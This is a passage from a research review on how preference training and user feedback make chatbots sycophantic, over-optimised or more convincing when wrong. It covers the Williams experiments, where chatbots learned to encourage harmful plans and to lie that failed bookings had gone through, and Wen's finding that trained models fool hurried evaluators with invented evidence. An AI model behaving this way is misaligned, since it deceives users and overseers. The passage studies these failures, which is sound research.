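Raters' choices also might not fit the formula. They might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no single scale can represent. Even then, a preference for agreement guarantees a reward gap if the preference is large enough compared with the reward model's errors. This requires a fairly accurate reward model. If all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, a uniform 60% preference guarantees a gap only when the reward model's predictions for these pairs are wrong by less than 3.6 percentage points on average.

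Raters prefer answers that agree with whatever the user believes, so a dataset with equal numbers of prompts from both sides of a dispute can still contain this preference. Raters may find agreement more supportive, or they may share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that the problem is worse when people rate answers to their own prompts. Better statistical methods would not help in either case, because a reward model that learned the raters' choices perfectly would also learn this preference.

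### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using prompts from a test set by Sharma and colleagues that combines factual questions with a user's opinion. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says they think so but aren't really sure. In others, the user challenges an answer the model has already given and asks whether it is sure.

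For each prompt, the researchers generated 128 responses. Hidden instructions told the model to support the user's view in 64 of them and to put factual accuracy first in the other 64. The researchers then scored the responses with three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons and ranging from roughly 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

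The researchers then divided the prompts by which kind of response had scored higher, and applied best-of-N selection to drafts from a different model. As the theory predicts, selecting from more drafts made the chosen answer more sycophantic on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the others.

A reward model that scored at random would favour agreement on about half the prompts, so the 30 to 40% figure means these models favoured correction overall. The figure also counts a tiny lead in score the same as a large one. Still, the experiment shows that the preference varies by prompt, and that a reward model which mostly favours the truth can still push a chatbot towards agreement on a large minority of questions.

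Some of the measured lead may not be due to agreement. The responses were written to instructions, and an instruction to support the user probably also makes the tone more encouraging. The researchers did not control for length or strength of sentiment, and they acknowledge that reward models may have been responding to style. Agreeing with the user is also not always a mistake in these prompts; one, for example, asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

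The selection test shows that a reward model's bias when scoring one model's responses also appears when it scores another's. It is weaker evidence about training, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and chose the drafts. Shapira and colleagues also compared a fine-tuned model with a version that had gone through reinforcement learning, and the reinforcement-learned version was more sycophantic. A single pair of models cannot show that the reward gap was the cause. The theorems also assume that responses are optimised exactly and separately for each prompt. A real network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a habit learned on one topic may spread to others.

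### How much preference training adds in released models

Developers of some open models publish versions saved between training stages, which lets researchers see when sycophancy appears. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) reports that sycophancy rises from the raw text predictor to the final model in all three model families studied. In two of them, SmolLM3 and Tülu 3, most of the rise comes before preference training. That training then leaves sycophancy unchanged in SmolLM3 and raises it by 7.2 percentage points in Tülu 3, mainly on philosophical topics.

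These results fit the theory better than the title suggests. The theorems describe the change from the base policy, which here is the fine-tuned model, and don't cover how that model came to agree with users. If fine-tuning has raised the share of agreeing answers from near zero to 20%, the later stage has far more of them to amplify. But the results are evidence against the view that raters' preferences are the main source of sycophancy in every model.

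In OLMo 3 7B, another open model, the rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubles during direct preference optimisation and persists through later reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). The study's preference pairs did not come from human raters. A GPT model judged the answers in some pairs, and others came from delta learning, which pairs an answer from a stronger model with one from a weaker model. Training on the delta-learning pairs alone made the model even more sycophantic than training on the full dataset. The relative sycophancy of the models that wrote the chosen and rejected answers predicted how sycophantic the trained model became, so a chatbot can acquire the habit from its training pairs even if no rater preferred it.

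Yao and colleagues argue that such studies disagree partly because of how researchers measure sycophancy. A common measure is how often a model changes its answer after the user states a view. That depends on how strongly the user's view influences the model and how firmly the model held its answer beforehand. Post-training changes this firmness far more than the user's influence. A model may therefore change its answers more often because it holds them less firmly, even if the user's opinion influences it no more than before.

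### When more optimisation makes answers worse

Before most of this work on sycophancy, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied a related problem, over-optimisation, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They examined how the quality of a model's answers changes as the model is optimised harder against a learned reward. Enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the raters. They trained much smaller reward models on its choices, optimised a chatbot against those, and tracked both scores. The score from the smaller model kept rising, while the score from the 6-billion-parameter model rose at first and then fell.

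The curves had a regular shape. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b as constants fitted to each reward model, the true gain was close to

d(a − b × d) for best-of-N selection, and d(a − b × log d) for reinforcement learning

The first expression peaks at d = a/2b and returns to zero at twice that distance. The researchers settled on it using up to 1,000 drafts per prompt, and it still held at 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but the reward models learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. The KL penalty acted like stopping the training early and did not improve quality at a given distance from the start, though the researchers caution that this could depend on their settings.

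Gao and colleagues blame the fall mainly on responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model will keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of why developers could miss the problem. A model gives two ordinary answers 49% of the time each and a third, worse answer 2% of the time. The reward ranks the two ordinary answers correctly, so it looks sound on 98% of the output, but it gives the third answer the highest score. Strong optimisation then makes the model give that answer more often.

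Over-optimisation is a different problem from the one in the email example. Gao and colleagues measured the gap between a reward model and its raters, and they note that their experiment leaves out any gap between what raters choose and what people want. If the raters had liked flattery, the model standing in for them would have scored more flattering answers as better. More data makes the reward model match the raters more closely, which reduces over-optimisation but also makes it easier for the reward model to learn any taste for validation they have.

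*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same rise and fall in direct preference optimisation and similar methods, which have no separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements to measure quality. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, adds that the decline can begin before the first pass through the training data is complete.

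Extra data brings diminishing gains. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence, a measure of how far the model moves from its starting point. They tested the part about data using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, with a 70-billion-parameter model in place of raters, and the formula fitted closely. Over that range, ignoring constants, 500 times as much data increases the possible gain by only about 40%. The formula implies that developers should increase the permitted divergence only as fast as the logarithm of the amount of data. They have not yet tested this rule on human preferences or on a chatbot trained by reinforcement learning.

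### Features other than agreement

The covariance result holds for agreement and for any other behaviour that a bounded number can describe, so g could instead measure warmth, confidence, length or use of the user's name. For the behaviour to become more common, the base policy must already show it some of the time, and responses that show it must have a larger average weight than those that don't.

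Training can also strengthen a behaviour that raters don't care about, if it varies with something they like. For example, if validating answers tend to be longer and raters like longer answers, training will make validation more common. This makes it hard to trace a chatbot's habit back to a particular preference among raters.

Length is the clearest parallel. Singhal and colleagues saw answers more than double in length after training on ratings that only slightly favoured longer ones. A loss of variety may be another case. Post-trained models asked for a random choice are known to keep giving the same one, and *Sample What You Say* (2026) lists raters' taste for typical-sounding text among the proposed causes.

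But Shapira and colleagues tested only agreement. To apply their prediction to another trait, such as warmth, researchers would have to measure how often the fine-tuned model is warm and how a given reward model scores its warm and cool answers to the same prompts. Knowing that people generally like warmth is not enough, because the reward gap for agreement changed direction from one prompt to the next.

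## What changes when the feedback comes from the chatbot's own users?

How much training rewards agreement over disagreement depends on who compares the answers. Companies can train on user feedback as well as on hired raters' judgements. Users wrote the prompt and have a stake in the answer, and they tend to react at once, before sending the email or trying the recipe they asked for.

User feedback includes thumbs-up clicks and choices between side-by-side answers, as well as signals from ordinary use, such as whether someone asks for a new answer, keeps talking or comes back the next week. Conversation length and retention (the share of users who return after a given time) measure engagement, which is how much people use a chatbot, whether or not it benefits them.

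When users choose between two answers, they produce the same kind of data as a hired rater's comparison, so the Bradley-Terry formula still applies. A thumbs-up rates one answer without comparing it to another, so developers can instead train a model to predict the probability of a thumbs-up and use that as the reward. Such ratings are also rare. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on about one message in a thousand. A reward model trained on hearts therefore reflects the tastes of people who leave them, in the kinds of conversation where they do so.

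Companies still have good reasons to want this data. It is free, satisfied users use the product more, and the data could help fit a chatbot to individual tastes (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*).

### What users notice and what they miss

Han and colleagues at Meta argue that hired raters represent users poorly, because raters follow researchers' guidelines and may have different priorities from users. Users also know things that aren't in the transcript. A programmer soon finds out whether the suggested code runs, and someone who asks how to apologise to their mother knows how she would take a particular phrase.

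An experiment with older chatbots partly supports this argument. In *Online vs Offline*, Svikhnushina and Pu (2024) used conversations in which people had acted out an emotional situation with one of four chatbots and then rated it. They paid other people to read and rate the same conversations. The participants' ratings depended on whether the situation was happy or unhappy, by an amount that varied between chatbots. The readers' ratings showed only that some chatbots were better than others. For individual conversations, the readers' scores had a correlation of just 0.32 with the participants', compared with 0.58 for scores from GPT-4, which was given detailed instructions. Some of the difference between readers and participants was probably noise, since the readers barely agreed with one another. The ratings covered qualities such as empathy and likability, so the experiment did not test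 sycophancy.

Users overlook some faults too. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) compared emotional-support replies written in the style of a friend with ones written in the style of a therapist. The friendly replies contained more endorsement and did less to help the person see the problem differently. Of the replies in which two trained annotators both marked endorsement, only 60% were also marked by a majority of lay raters, although lay raters seldom reported endorsement that wasn't there. People who don't notice that a reply takes their side can't mark it down for that, even if they would object on reflection.

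### Rating answers to one's own questions

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that having people rate answers to their own prompts, which they call author-coupled labelling, leads to more sycophantic rewards and chatbots than using independent raters. They base this on self-agreement, the tendency of a rater who shares the user's mistake to prefer the answer that repeats it.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that people who hold a certain misconception pick the agreeing answer 70% of the time, and everyone else picks it 35% of the time. If one hired rater in ten holds the misconception, the group picks the agreeing answer 38.5% of the time, and the reward gap is ln(0.385/0.615), or −0.47. If the judges are instead the users who stated the misconception, all of them hold it, and the gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or +0.85. For a chatbot that agrees 20% of the time before training, training at β = 1 would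 lower that rate to 14% using the raters' choices and raise it to 37% using the users' choices.

Shapira and colleagues did not test the conjecture, and no one else appears to have published a test. In a direct test, the people who wrote the prompts and a group of strangers would judge the same pairs of answers, and researchers would then train a separate reward model on each group's choices.

The conjecture could be wrong for some kinds of question. Someone about to act on an answer has more reason than a contractor to care whether it is right, and a person who runs faulty code may discover the fault within a minute. Agreement with the user's own views should matter most when users are unlikely to discover a mistake so quickly, as with political opinions or a user's view of their own behaviour.

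Hired raters can be in the same position as users. Williams and colleagues note that in some of Anthropic's early work the raters chatted with the model themselves, so they judged answers to their own messages. If someone other than the message's writer rated the answers, the other source of bias that Shapira and colleagues describe would remain, since an independent rater may still choose the answer that agrees with the writer because it is kinder.

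### Chai's experiment with engagement

Chai Research made an early public attempt to reward chatbots directly for engagement. Its app lets people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) argue that a social chatbot is meant to entertain, so developers should judge it by how long people talk to it and whether they return.

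They used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, fine-tuned on novels and other literature because training on ordinary dialogue had made the replies bland. They trained a small reward model on records of the app's conversations and used it to pick the best of four drafts from the chatbot, without training the chatbot itself further on users' feedback.

The researchers compared three reward models. One predicted whether the user would keep talking, another whether the user would accept the reply without pressing the button for a new one, and the third whether both would happen. They ran an A/B test, in which separate groups of users receive different versions of a product, and followed new users for thirty days. The table shows the changes relative to the same chatbot without a reward model.

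| The reward model predicted that the user would | Conversation length | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep talking | +23.6% | +12.1% (± 4.4) |
| Not ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% (± 4.5) |
| Do both | +16.8% | +30.3% (± 4.5) |

These are relative increases. If 10% of users were still active on day 30 without a reward model, a 30.3% increase would raise that share to about 13%.

The version that lengthened conversations most had the smallest effect on retention. The version that avoided replies users would reject had little effect on conversation length but improved retention roughly twice as much, though the margins of error are wide.

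Star ratings also suggest that negative signals were more useful than positive ones. About 84% of ratings were four stars, the maximum. A reward model trained to predict four-star ratings did not clearly increase conversation length, while one trained to predict ratings of at least two stars increased it by about 9%. This fits OpenAI's remark that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

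Engagement also depends on things other than the text. When the researchers added one second of delay to the replies, conversations became 3% shorter.

The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. GPT-J was a weak model even then, and selecting among its drafts can't show what reinforcement learning on the same signals would have done. The paper still has placeholders where several numbers should be. The researchers measured how much people used the app, but not whether the selected replies were more flattering or whether the people who came back were better off.

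### Training on hearts at Meta

Han and colleagues trained the chatbot itself and examined how its replies changed. They chose hearts as their signal partly because hearts correlated with retention. When the share of hearts on a user's first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. The same increase in thumbs-up clicks was associated with 5% higher odds. This is a correlation, and people who already like a chatbot may both leave hearts and come back.

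The researchers trained a reward model on a million of the chatbot's replies to predict whether a reply would get a heart. They then trained versions of Llama 3 70B with rewards for helpfulness, safety and hearts. They kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and varied the weight on hearts. Each version answered at least a million live prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
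|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | (baseline) | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase raised the share of messages that received a heart from 0.1% to 0.128%, or 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. The smaller increase is uncertain, with a 95% interval from under 1% to about 19%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one person may send many.

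Replies became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

The rise in goodbyes is a clear case of over-optimisation. People tend to leave a heart as they finish a conversation, so the reward model learned to favour farewells. The version with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Different user signals can push a chatbot in opposite directions. Chai had rewarded replies that kept the conversation going, whereas Meta's signal favoured replies that ended it.

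The reward model also sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals, since users seldom like being refused, and it was poor at telling factual answers from false ones. The researchers relied on the helpfulness and safety rewards to make up for these faults. They say both qualities were maintained, but the helpfulness score dropped 16% and safety scores also fell. They attribute the drops to a limit on how much a given amount of training can improve, so giving more weight to hearts means less improvement in other qualities.

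### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI relied heavily on user feedback to train GPT-4o even before the update that made the model notorious. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* that ChatGPT asked users to choose between two responses millions of times a day, and that OpenAI trained the model on their choices. People involved in the training said the company called this "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. Early versions trained heavily on these choices were not much better on internal tests of science or reasoning. But users liked the model, and engineers kept using the choices in later updates, although some staff had warned that relying on them too much could make the model unsafe.

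OpenAI began releasing the April update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, and OpenAI says it also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. On Tuesday afternoon, according to Fortune, chief executive Sam Altman announced that the rollback was complete for free users and would reach paying users later.

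The update combined several changes, including ways to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One of them added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change may have played a part, and that together they weakened the company's primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company wrote that user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable answers and so probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. Memory of a user's earlier conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

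Changing only the weights given to the two signals can make training favor agreement with the user. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal scores an agreeing answer 0.4 below a correction, while the thumbs signal scores it 0.6 above. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the agreeing answer's combined reward is 0.20 lower than the correction's, so training makes agreement less common. With the same scores but equal weights of 0.5, its combined reward is 0.10 higher, so training makes agreement more common.

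OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before the release. Its automated tests generally gave good results, but none of the tests it used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Users in a small A/B test also seemed to like the new model. OpenAI normally judges these tests by thumbs clicks, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. Expert testers were less comfortable. Some were more concerned about the change in tone and style, and some said the model felt slightly off, but they had not been asked to look for sycophancy. Given favourable test results, OpenAI chose to release the update despite the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

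OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had given a simpler explanation, that the update focused too much on short-term feedback. The later account is more detailed and more cautious. It includes no measurements, and OpenAI did not report retraining the model with one change removed at a time, so outsiders cannot tell how much the thumbs reward contributed. OpenAI did not go as far as the common story that thumbs-up clicks made GPT-4o sycophantic.

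The decision to release is easier to interpret, since OpenAI says it went ahead because of the positive signals from users. Their preferences were therefore used twice, as a reward during training and as a reason to approve the result. The online essay *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them* argues that the second use is also a kind of optimisation. If a company keeps only the updates that improve retention, its models will drift towards whatever retains people, even if training never explicitly rewards retention. The argument is sound up to a point, but choosing among updates is a much weaker form of selection than training. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, while Meta's training on hearts took around 10,000 steps.

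### Users who can be swayed

Live tests like these report averages across all users. Williams and colleagues asked what happens when only some users reward harmful replies. Testing this on real people would have been expensive and ethically doubtful, so they had language models play the users and give the feedback. Their chatbot, Llama 3 8B Instruct, had already been through safety training. They collected conversations with thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, trained the chatbot to produce more replies like the approved ones and fewer like the others, and repeated the process.

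In the first tests, every simulated user gave feedback that the chatbot could exploit. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging users' harmful plans, telling them that failed bookings had gone through, and endorsing extreme political views. It learned to do this because the simulated users gave such replies better ratings.

The researchers then varied the users in one of these settings, where people ask a therapist-like chatbot for support. Background notes described some users as dependent on the chatbot and easily convinced, and the others as independent. Only the easily convinced users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour. Even when they made up 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while still giving the other 98% appropriate advice. The same thing happened when the notes described no one as gullible.

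The exact solution to the training problem helps explain why such a small group is enough. It treats each prompt separately, and here the prompt includes clues about the user. If the clues identify someone who rewards encouragement, encouragement is the best reply to that prompt, regardless of how other users would react. A chatbot that treated all users the same would earn less reward.

Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often missed the change, with the trained chatbots scoring no worse. When only 2% of users were easily swayed, the difference from the original model disappeared. Filtering the training data helped only partly. In the booking conversations, the researchers used another model to remove harmful examples. The chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk users out of booking at all, which the filter was less likely to catch.

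A model trained on hired raters' feedback has less opportunity to learn this kind of targeting. As Williams and colleagues note, it usually has no information about who will rate its answer, so it can learn only what works on raters on average. A user's messages contain plenty of clues about the user, and a chatbot with memory can also draw on earlier conversations. OpenAI's remark that memory sometimes worsened sycophancy is compatible with targeting, but it doesn't show that training taught GPT-4o to treat susceptible people differently.

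The experiment shows that a fairly simple training method can produce such a strategy when the feedback rewards it, but not how often real people give that feedback. The conversations contained only one or two rounds, and the researchers call one of their settings unrealistic. They did find the same harmful behaviours in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters.

### What companies say about user feedback now

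Neither OpenAI nor Meta has stopped using user feedback. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to change how it collects and uses feedback so as to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". It also promised to let users choose among several default personalities, and later added tests for sycophancy to its release process.

Long-term satisfaction is a sensible aim, but it is hard to measure. Retention, the obvious measure, is flawed because people can keep coming back to something that does them no good. It is also hard to trace to particular replies. Han and colleagues warn that long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to predict than hearts, but they still name retention, engagement and trust as goals for future training.

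The researchers also recommend using the heart model to vet new chatbots before release. Across ten earlier versions of Meta's chatbot, none trained for hearts, the model's average predicted score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. Meta could therefore block a version that people would like less before anyone had used it. They add that Meta should combine this check with others for factual accuracy, helpfulness and safety, because the heart model mainly measures positive tone.

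Competition gives companies a reason to rely more on users' reactions. In December 2025, Altman told OpenAI's staff to concentrate on ChatGPT because of the threat from Google. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that he wanted to make "better use of user signals". Futurism interpreted this as boosting engagement even if it made ChatGPT more sycophantic, but the phrase could equally refer to finding the answers that users reject.

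Some users liked the qualities that OpenAI was trying to rein in. Fortune (2026) describes a small group who begged Altman not to shut GPT-4o down, one of whom wrote that only this model had made them feel loved. OpenAI said that in developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 it took account of feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". Users of the newer models can choose a friendly style and adjust the warmth and enthusiasm. A user who picks a warmer setting has explicitly asked for warmth, which can't be inferred from a thumbs-up on a flattering answer. But it is unclear from OpenAI's statement, as Fortune reports it, whether the company also used the feedback about GPT-4o as a reward in training or only as advice to its designers.

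## Does the training make wrong answers more convincing?

A rater with three minutes to check a claim about a long story can skim part of the story, look at the quotations in the answer and judge whether the argument is coherent. A well-made wrong answer may pass these checks, as a correct one usually will.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) uses three rewards to describe the problem. The first, R*, is true correctness, which experts with unlimited time or a full set of tests could establish. The second, R_human, is the verdict of a person short of time. Training optimizes only the third, R_train, a score that stands in for that person's verdict and usually comes from a reward model.

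Suppose a chatbot is right half the time, and half of its right answers and half of its wrong ones come with a polished argument. (The numbers here are invented.) The reward model scores polished answers 1 higher than clumsy ones, whether or not they are right. After training at β = 2, 88% of the answers are polished and exactly half are still right. If hurried people accept 70% of polished answers and 30% of clumsy ones, they now accept 65% of the wrong answers, up from 50%.

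In the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured, R_train keeps rising while R_human falls, and raters would notice that the answers had got worse. Here R_human rises too, so the people checking the model see an improvement.

### The experiment with hurried evaluators

Wen and colleagues tested this on two tasks with models of about 7 billion parameters. In the reading task, a version of Llama 2 chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens. People working without a time limit had established the right answers. In the programming task, a version of DeepSeek-Coder wrote solutions to difficult problems, which had an average of 34 tests each.

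The researchers first fine-tuned both models on examples, then applied reinforcement learning. For the reading model, they used either a general reward model, trained on Chatbot Arena votes, or a task-specific one, trained on people's judgements of arguments about such passages. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two simplest tests. They chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

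Thirty-five native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the reading answers. They could see the passage and had three minutes per answer. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The researchers had already dropped ten candidates from each group, for reasons such as agreeing blindly with the model or submitting judgements that looked like ChatGPT's. The researchers paid evaluators more for correct verdicts and didn't tell them which version of the model they were judging.

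| Set-up | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that discusses the experiment, reports a change of −1.8 points for the general reward. The last column compares the same questions before and after reinforcement learning, including only those that the model got wrong both times.

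With the task-specific reward, the evaluators did worse than a coin toss. They also seem to have made more mistakes of both kinds. Approval rose by 6.0 points and errors by 15.6. If correctness stayed level, wrong answers that people accepted must have grown by about 11 percentage points of all answers, and right answers that they did not accept by about 5. (The researchers counted "unsure" as not accepting.) So this training did not simply make every answer more convincing.

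Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the set-up, so a few gullible evaluators cannot explain the results. People did not put in less effort either. The programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, an average of 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests.

Wen and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to reward models for answers that were actually correct. The models then gave correct answers more often, and people's acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than it had with training on human ratings.

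### How the answers changed

Before reinforcement learning, the reading model's wrong answers were often easy to recognize. An argument might begin by defending one option and end by defending the other, or quote something irrelevant. After training, the arguments were more consistent and their reasoning errors harder to spot. The model invented evidence both before and after training, but evaluators found the later evidence more believable. In one case, made-up statistics persuaded an evaluator that the answer was right. The model also quoted real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, which could mislead even someone who checked the quotations.

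After the training, the wrong programs were harder to read. They had fewer separate named parts and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied more on running tests, and some of the programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. The training also removed some of the careless slips that programmers look for first. In one example, the program written before the training passed 58.3% of the problem's full set of tests and the one written after it passed only 26.8%, but the evaluator caught the mistake only in the first.

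### What a re-examination found

Wen and colleagues describe their set-up as standard RLHF, unlike earlier studies, which prompted or trained models to mislead on purpose. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute this description. They read the code and found that the reward models in the reading task never received the passage. The models scored each argument using only the question, the two options and the argument itself, so they could reward plausibility but had almost no way to reward correctness.

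During training, the code cut each passage the chatbot read to fewer than 500 tokens, and GPT-4o judged that 86 to 88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. On questions with two options, the model's accuracy was about 52% before reinforcement learning and 50% after it. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. A model without the information it needs can hardly learn to answer correctly, so training can improve only how it argues for its answers.

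The original researchers defend the missing passages as realistic, since people with little time can't check a long text for every answer. An appendix to their paper lists the reward model's inputs without the passage, though the main text doesn't discuss the omission. The first author also told Chandna and colleagues that human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other help, including a tool for verifying quotations. The defence has some force for the reward model, because real raters often judge without the source. It is much weaker for the chatbot, because a developer who wanted right answers about a passage would supply it.

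Chandna and colleagues then re-ran the general-reward version with the full passages. They also switched to Llama 3.1 8B, which can take in longer texts, had it reason before answering, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose with it. They conclude that the missing text caused the original problem. But when they removed the full passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance and didn't fall as the reward rose, so the choice of model or the wording of the prompts must have mattered too.

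They did not repeat the test with human evaluators, which is the only way to tell whether the model's wrong answers had become more convincing. That could still have happened even though the model was right 72% of the time. Higher accuracy would offset some of the harm. If acceptance of wrong answers had risen from 41% to 65% in the new run, as it did with the original task-specific reward, the share of all answers that were both wrong and accepted would have fallen slightly, from 21% to 18%.

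Evaluators accepted more wrong answers from the trained models in all three set-ups, and the critique doesn't change that finding. It does undermine the claim that ordinary RLHF was the cause. Chandna and colleagues think the reported effects are probably much larger than a sound set-up would give. They accept that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they say this has happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback, but they are doubtful about the case of training on hired raters' judgements.

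The critique applies less to the programming result, but that result is also weaker evidence about human ratings. The experiment's code cut off the problem description in about a third of cases and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs. Chandna and colleagues did not re-run this task with the faults corrected. The reward came from two simple tests rather than a score learned from ratings, so the result shows what happens when a model trains against a shallow check. Human raters' checks may be just as shallow. Evaluators' verdicts correlated more closely with the two-test reward (0.59) than with true correctness (0.49), and almost as closely with the reward as with each other (0.63).

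### Other models, and evaluators who can search

People can also accept more errors simply if the model gives more wrong answers. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) compared 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on sums, anagrams, geography, science questions and tasks such as reformatting text. They sorted responses into correct, incorrect and avoidant, which included refusals and text that didn't answer the question. Models with instruction tuning or human feedback were right more often than raw text predictors. They also avoided answering much less often, but a good part of the responses that replaced avoidance were wrong.

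Suppose a raw model gets 40 of 100 questions right, avoids 40 and gets 20 wrong, while the trained version gets 60 right, avoids 5 and gets 35 wrong. If people accept 40% of the wrong answers from each, they accept 8 errors from the raw model and 14 from the trained one, even though no single error has become more convincing. When Zhou and colleagues asked people to check models' answers, the participants often marked wrong ones as correct. Such mistakes were rare only on easy sums and a wider range of anagrams, which are simple to verify.

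This evidence covers larger models than Wen and colleagues used, including GPT-4, but it can't isolate the effect of preference training. The trained BLOOM models, for instance, learned from example tasks without human feedback. Most of the people checking answers were not experts, and the study did not include models that use tools or elaborate reasoning.

Evaluators with a search engine do better, though they still make many mistakes. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind had people use online research to check 1,918 sentences from responses by Gemini, Google's chatbot. Individual evaluators were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote among them was right 80.6% of the time. An AI checker that could also search the web reached 87.7%. In a later round, when the pool of evaluators had more practice, individuals reached 82.7% without AI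 help.

The researchers also tested how people respond to an AI system's case for its verdict. They focused on the 280 sentences the checker was least confident about and varied how much of its output the evaluators could see.

| What evaluators saw | Accuracy when the checker was right | Accuracy when the checker was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
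| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly below 61.5% |

When the AI checker gave a reasoned argument for a wrong verdict, people made mistakes they would have avoided alone, even though they could search the web and had been warned that the checker might be wrong. Showing them only the sources did not have this effect. In the later round, showing evaluators the full output, including the checker's confidence, made them less accurate overall than working unaided. But Jain and colleagues did not compare a model before and after preference training, so their results don't show whether RLHF makes AI explanations more misleading.

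No one appears to have published an experiment that would settle whether training on human preferences makes current chatbots' wrong answers more convincing. Such an experiment would compare a strong model's answers from before and after the training. The model and its reward model would have all the information they need, and the people judging the answers would have time and a search engine.

### No intention to deceive is needed

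A model can learn to mislead people without planning to. In the example with polished and clumsy arguments, training makes polished wrong answers more common because they score well, whether or not anything in the model represents them as wrong. Wen and colleagues call the result "unintended sophistry", meaning that the developers did not intend it.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) describes the problem as indifference to the truth, which differs from lying because a liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it. The paper presents evidence from versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, again small models, that RLHF makes models more indifferent to the truth.

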